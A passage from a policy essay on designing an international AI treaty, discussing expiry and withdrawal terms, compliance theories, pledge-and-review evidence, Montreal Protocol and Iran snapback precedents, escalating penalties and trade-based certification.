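Expiry also makes secret cheating more attractive, though doubts about renewal do little damage unless cheating is slow to detect. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose that each government gives the next period 90% of the weight of the current one and expects everyone to race if the agreement lapses. If cheating comes to light after one period, a government will restrain itself in the last period before expiry if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 6%. If it can hide cheating for the last ten periods, that threshold rises to about 93%.

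A single short extension may not help. New START allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia used it in 2021, so they could not extend the treaty again under its terms when it expired in 2026. Its predecessor, START, expired in December 2009, and New START did not take effect until February 2011, which left 14 months without treaty inspections.

The withdrawal clause further weakens Finke's five-year term, because a government that can decide for itself what counts as an extraordinary event has in effect promised restraint for only four months at a time. MIRI's draft, by contrast, has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that others may still attack its AI facilities if it pursues superintelligence. Those terms would deter a small country from leaving, but a large country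 would more probably refuse to join.

Drafters could make waiting less rewarding without going so far. They could hold the vote on renewal a year before expiry, so that the others have time to respond to a refusal. They could also let the cap rise in steps after expiry, for instance tripling every six months, with inspections continuing until the last step. The government that had stockpiled 320,000 chips could then use only some of them at first.

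### Whether change should be easier in one direction

The case for making obligations easier to tighten than to loosen is that tightening too much is easier to undo. The Parties would lose some benefits until they corrected the error, but if they loosened the obligations too much and a developer published a dangerous model, nobody could recall the copies.

The Montreal Protocol used this kind of asymmetry. Its original 50% cut in CFCs was due to apply in 1998 unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to keep the cut did not have to win a vote, and any group with more than a third of consumption could keep it in place.

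An AI treaty could apply the same idea to a compute threshold. The threshold would fall to a sixth of its level each year, to match the estimated improvement in algorithms, unless two-thirds of the Parties voted for another figure. It would then cover roughly the same abilities even if a conference failed. But if the estimate were wrong and algorithms became only three times more efficient each year, the threshold after three years would be an eighth of the intended level, and the Parties would have to vote to raise it.

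Too strong a bias towards tightening could backfire. A government that cannot easily reverse a restriction has more reason to oppose it at the start, or to stay out of the agreement. Companies that already have advanced models might also welcome a cap that newer rivals can never get lifted. Finke warns that some groups may work to keep restrictions in place after AI development has become safe.

The asymmetry should therefore be strongest where a mistake would be irreversible. A duty to withhold a dangerous model could begin when a technical body makes a finding and end only after a new test and a vote of the Parties. The Parties can tighten or loosen reporting and testing rules by the same majority, because they can restore a form or test dropped by mistake. For every restriction, the treaty should also set a date by which the Parties must vote on whether to loosen it, so that a government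 that thinks it is no longer necessary can make its case without threatening to leave.

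## What happens when a party falls short

One of the Parties will eventually miss a duty, whatever terms they agree on. Suppose Northland's government has seven days to withhold a dangerous model, and the model is still on sale after thirty. The government may have read "reliably" differently from its neighbours, or it may lack a law that lets it give the order. It may also have decided that the model earns too much to withdraw. A discussion could solve the first problem and legal help could solve the second, but the third may need a penalty. Scholars disagree about how often governments break treaties for the third reason.

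### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. A government joins only after its own ministries have bargained over the terms. Following the rule then takes less effort than repeatedly recalculating its interests, and an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues who take it for granted. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes expect the cause to be usually unclear wording, a government without the means to do what it promised, or social and economic changes that take time. Their remedies are therefore clarification, help and patience. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

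They admit that nobody can prove governments generally comply. An observer would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their best examples come from the Cold War. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, but nearly all the accusations were open to dispute.

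The exception was a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. A 1972 treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union had earlier put other radars as far as 400 kilometres inland, and some observers thought the United States had encouraged it to go further by not reacting. Even a mild response to a doubtful case can therefore be useful, because it shows a government that others are watching.

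Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high, but argue that this is because governments choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. For example, the American-Soviet SALT II agreement let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, which closely matched what both sides had planned. They compare the mistake of reading high compliance as success to that of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears very few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras now play easier pieces.

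Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the gap between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. In their model, two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each retaliates for a set time if the other cheats. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but real trade agreements followed the same pattern. When governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also ended the accused country's power to veto retaliation.

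Some violations are deliberate, as happened under the naval treaty of 1922. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such ships was 33,000. The United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, which shows that ambiguity and self-interest can contribute to the same breach.

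The three innocent causes do not explain every case either. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe, was clearly worded and gave governments enough time. Governments with greater political capacity still complied no better than the rest.

Both theories predict good compliance with duties that require little, but they differ about deep duties, which require a lot. An AI agreement could contain both kinds. Sending other governments a list of tests would be easy for the United States or China, so reminders and technical help should usually be enough. Withholding a model that would earn billions is a deep duty, and a government is more likely to comply if it would lose something by not complying.

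### A test of pledge and review

Under pledge and review, each Party sets its own target and the Parties review the results together. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change uses this system and relies on dialogue rather than penalties. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the idea on 195 German students in groups of five.

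Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. A catastrophe would cost every member €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and each further chip cut the chance by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

The students faced a prisoner's dilemma, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment with an uncertain threshold. Above 50 chips, each €1 chip a student gave was worth €0.45 to that student and €2.25 to the whole group.

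The students first chose a group target, then made individual pledges, then contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. In three of the four versions, students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

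| Choice | Average without a review | Effect of adding a review |
|---|---|---|
| Group target | 84 chips | Clearly higher when students expected a review after the pledges or at the end |
| Total pledges | 75 chips | Somewhat higher, mainly because targets were higher |
| Actual contributions | 58 chips | 19% higher with a review at the end, but no clear effect from the earlier reviews |

With a review at the end, the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. Even this result is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the review had no effect.

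Students who had pledged a lot and contributed little received worse grades at the final review, but a bad grade did not stop anyone from keeping their chips. The six least successful groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and the other members then cut their own contributions. The eleven most successful groups had only one such member in total.

Governments face voters and journalists, so a bad review may hurt them more than it hurt the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But the students knew exactly how much everyone had contributed, and governments reviewing AI policies would lack such complete information. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviewing does harm, and they recommend combining reviews with other measures.

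### The Paris Agreement's record

The Paris Agreement requires every Party to submit a new climate pledge every five years, but each government chooses its own figure. The latest pledges were due on 10 February 2025, and all but about a dozen of the 195 Parties missed the deadline. By the end of September, only 60 had submitted or announced targets for 2035, although these covered 63% of global emissions. A compliance committee can question a late government and help it write a plan, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

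The pledges also fall short of the common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place. The pledges would cut yearly emissions by about 15% between 2019 and 2035, while a path to 2°C requires 35%. As in the experiment, governments promised less than their shared target required and were on course to do less than they had promised.

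The agreement may still have helped. When governments adopted it, the same UN programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C. Cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of the improvement, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

Pledge and review did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, which imposes no penalty for leaving. The US withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. An AI agreement built the same way would probably produce reports and ambitious targets, but it would do little to restrain a government that decided to race.

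### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They gathered 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of 82. Their data covered 53 treaties and 199 estimates of the treaties' effects.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit by signing and faced few consequences for doing nothing.

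Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Research on the torture convention was more favourable to reporting, and linked self-reports and expert questioning to less torture.

There are serious objections to drawing firm conclusions from this evidence:

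- Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Enforcement would then look effective even if it changed nothing.
- Governments that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, so comparing the two can mislead. But *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out that a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and also change what they do.
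- The researchers converted very different outcomes, from migration to child labour, to a common statistical scale. An average on that scale can hide one treaty that worked among several that failed.
- The review covered only treaties among more than two countries. It left out the American-Soviet arms treaties, which may be the closest model for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, but these problems can remain even when individual studies are sound. Poirier and Hoffman go too far in concluding that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, because finding no measurable effect does not show that there was none. Still, the results make it risky to rely on transparency alone for an AI agreement's most demanding duties.

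### Aid and trade rights in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol combines the two approaches. Another Party, the secretariat or the government in difficulty can refer a case of non-compliance to a committee of ten Parties. The committee recommends a response, and the full meeting of the Parties decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the protocol, including trade rights. Suspension is a real threat because Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol.

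Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy had collapsed, and its factories had no money to convert. The Parties supported international aid but tied it to progress reports. They also allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to a few former Soviet states, despite its objection. Donors paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

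This case fits both theories. Russia lacked capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but it also faced a loss of trade. Downs and colleagues would add that the protocol's early limits were shallow, since most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. Paying Russia to close old factories also cost the donors little compared with the harm the factories did. Aid would do little to persuade a government that already has the money and expertise to oversee its AI industry but prefers not to.

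In a later case, scientists reported in May 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. A year later, other scientists traced roughly 60% of the increase (with a wide margin of error) to the area around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The Parties did not suspend any of China's rights.

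Public evidence from abroad may have been enough because the Chinese government had no stake in the illegal factories. The same approach could work for AI when a company breaks the rules without its government's support. It would probably be less effective if the government had approved the breach.

### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an automatic penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more inspections, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Normally, restoring the sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

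The negotiators kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions by making their return the default, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one government was enough to bring the sanctions back.

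Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, so the procedure worked as its designers intended despite the opposition of two permanent members.

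The threat was meant to keep Iran within the deal's limits, but it failed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iran kept complying at first after the United States left the deal in 2018, but cut back as American sanctions intensified. By mid-2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal allowed no more than 3.67%. Restoring the sanctions did not reverse this. Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made that September, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

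The failure had causes besides the mechanism. Iran lost much of the deal's economic benefit when American sanctions returned in 2018, so the threat of UN sanctions had less force. The European governments also waited six years after Iran's first breaches to use snapback, partly because using it would have destroyed the deal they hoped to save. Smaller automatic penalties would have been easier to use early.

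Drafters also need to specify who may start the process for responding to a violation. In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use its snapback provision to restore UN sanctions, but most of the Security Council refused to accept that it still had the right.

### A ladder of responses for AI

An AI agreement could start with mild responses and move automatically to stronger ones. The table shows how this might work if the United States or China failed to withhold a model that had met the trigger. The deadlines are illustrative.

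| Step | What happens | Who could apply it to the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The government explains the delay within 3 days | The secretariat or any Party |
| Expert visit | A joint team tests the model and checks the records within 14 days | A team from several institutes, but only if the host lets it in |
| Public finding | Experts publish their conclusion within 7 days of the visit or refusal | An independent panel that neither government can veto |
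| Loss of benefits | Other Parties suspend trade, chips or shared research | The other great power, or a large group of trading partners |
| Release of others | Parties harmed by the breach may suspend matching duties | The other great power, acting alone |

A query works best when a government has fallen short because of confusion or lack of capacity. Governments that report their own breaches would get the extra time and help at this stage, as Russia did. If a government does not answer, the case should go to the next step without a vote.

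The second step depends on the host state's consent, even if the treaty makes visits compulsory. Wasil and colleagues explain that the chemical weapons treaty allows challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice and bars the accused state from refusing them. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Foreign experts could not force their way into an American or Chinese data centre, so the agreement should treat a refusal as evidence for the panel to consider.

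The Security Council could not handle the third step, because both countries can veto its decisions. Nuclear treaty inspectors face this limit, since they can report a violation but must leave sanctions to the council and individual governments. An expert panel could at least publish a finding over the accused Party's objection. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing holding great powers to an AI agreement, unless the Parties build technical controls over one another's computing infrastructure. In some proposals, each Party would hold a digital key that the others need to run their AI systems, and could halt AI development by withholding it. Such controls would make the fourth step immediate, but few governments would want to give a rival that power.

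To deter a deliberate breach, the penalty has to cost the government more than it expects to gain. If a model earns $5 billion a month and the fourth step takes effect after three months, the breach is worth $15 billion. With a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $30 billion. No trade penalty would be large enough if the government believed that the model would give it a permanent military lead.

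Other governments can penalize both countries economically, but not equally. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They already restrict sales to China, so they would have to relax some restrictions under the agreement before they could threaten to restore them. China can limit exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, as it did in 2025. The European Union could restrict the sale of American AI services, although this would hurt its own businesses.

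The last step is the most credible because China and the United States could each stop restraining themselves without anyone's help if the other breached the agreement. The law of treaties already allows Parties to suspend their duties in some cases of serious breach. But suspension can recreate the race the agreement was meant to prevent, as in the repeated game described earlier.

The other parties should therefore be released from only some of their commitments at first. After Russia stopped inspections and suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, according to Wasil and colleagues. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons. If China blocked foreign audits, the United States could likewise suspend audits of its own developers but keep withholding dangerous models. It would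 lose some of its ability to check on China, but neither country would immediately release a model that could attack a power grid.

### Tying trade to certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes attaching economic costs to non-compliance. A new international organisation would certify countries whose laws and enforcement met agreed safety standards for civilian AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.

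The organisation would certify governments instead of companies, so it would not have to license every model. It would check whether each country had a competent regulator that enforced the rules. The pressure to join would grow with membership. Most governments could tolerate exclusion if certified countries bought 10% of their exports, but few could if the share were 80%. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked similarly.

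The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, offers a precedent for the certification itself. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks treat listed countries as risky, so many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists. Large states are harder to discipline. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to.

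The import ban would be much harder to apply than a ban on CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it. As more companies use AI, a strict ban could cover almost everything a country exports. Members could make the ban workable by limiting it to direct access to AI models, cloud computing and advanced chips. But a narrower ban would do less economic harm and so put less pressure on the excluded country.

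The proposal also leaves out military AI and, like any condition on market access, would do little about models that developers use only internally.

Certification is unlikely to restrain the United States or China against its will. If both helped to found the organisation, officials would hesitate to withdraw either country's certificate. If one stayed out, most other countries would have to choose between enforcing the ban and keeping a major trading partner. The system would be more useful if the two countries had already agreed on the rules and wanted to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker ones. Together they could close their markets to such a country and cut off its supply of chips, and few governments could withstand this for long.
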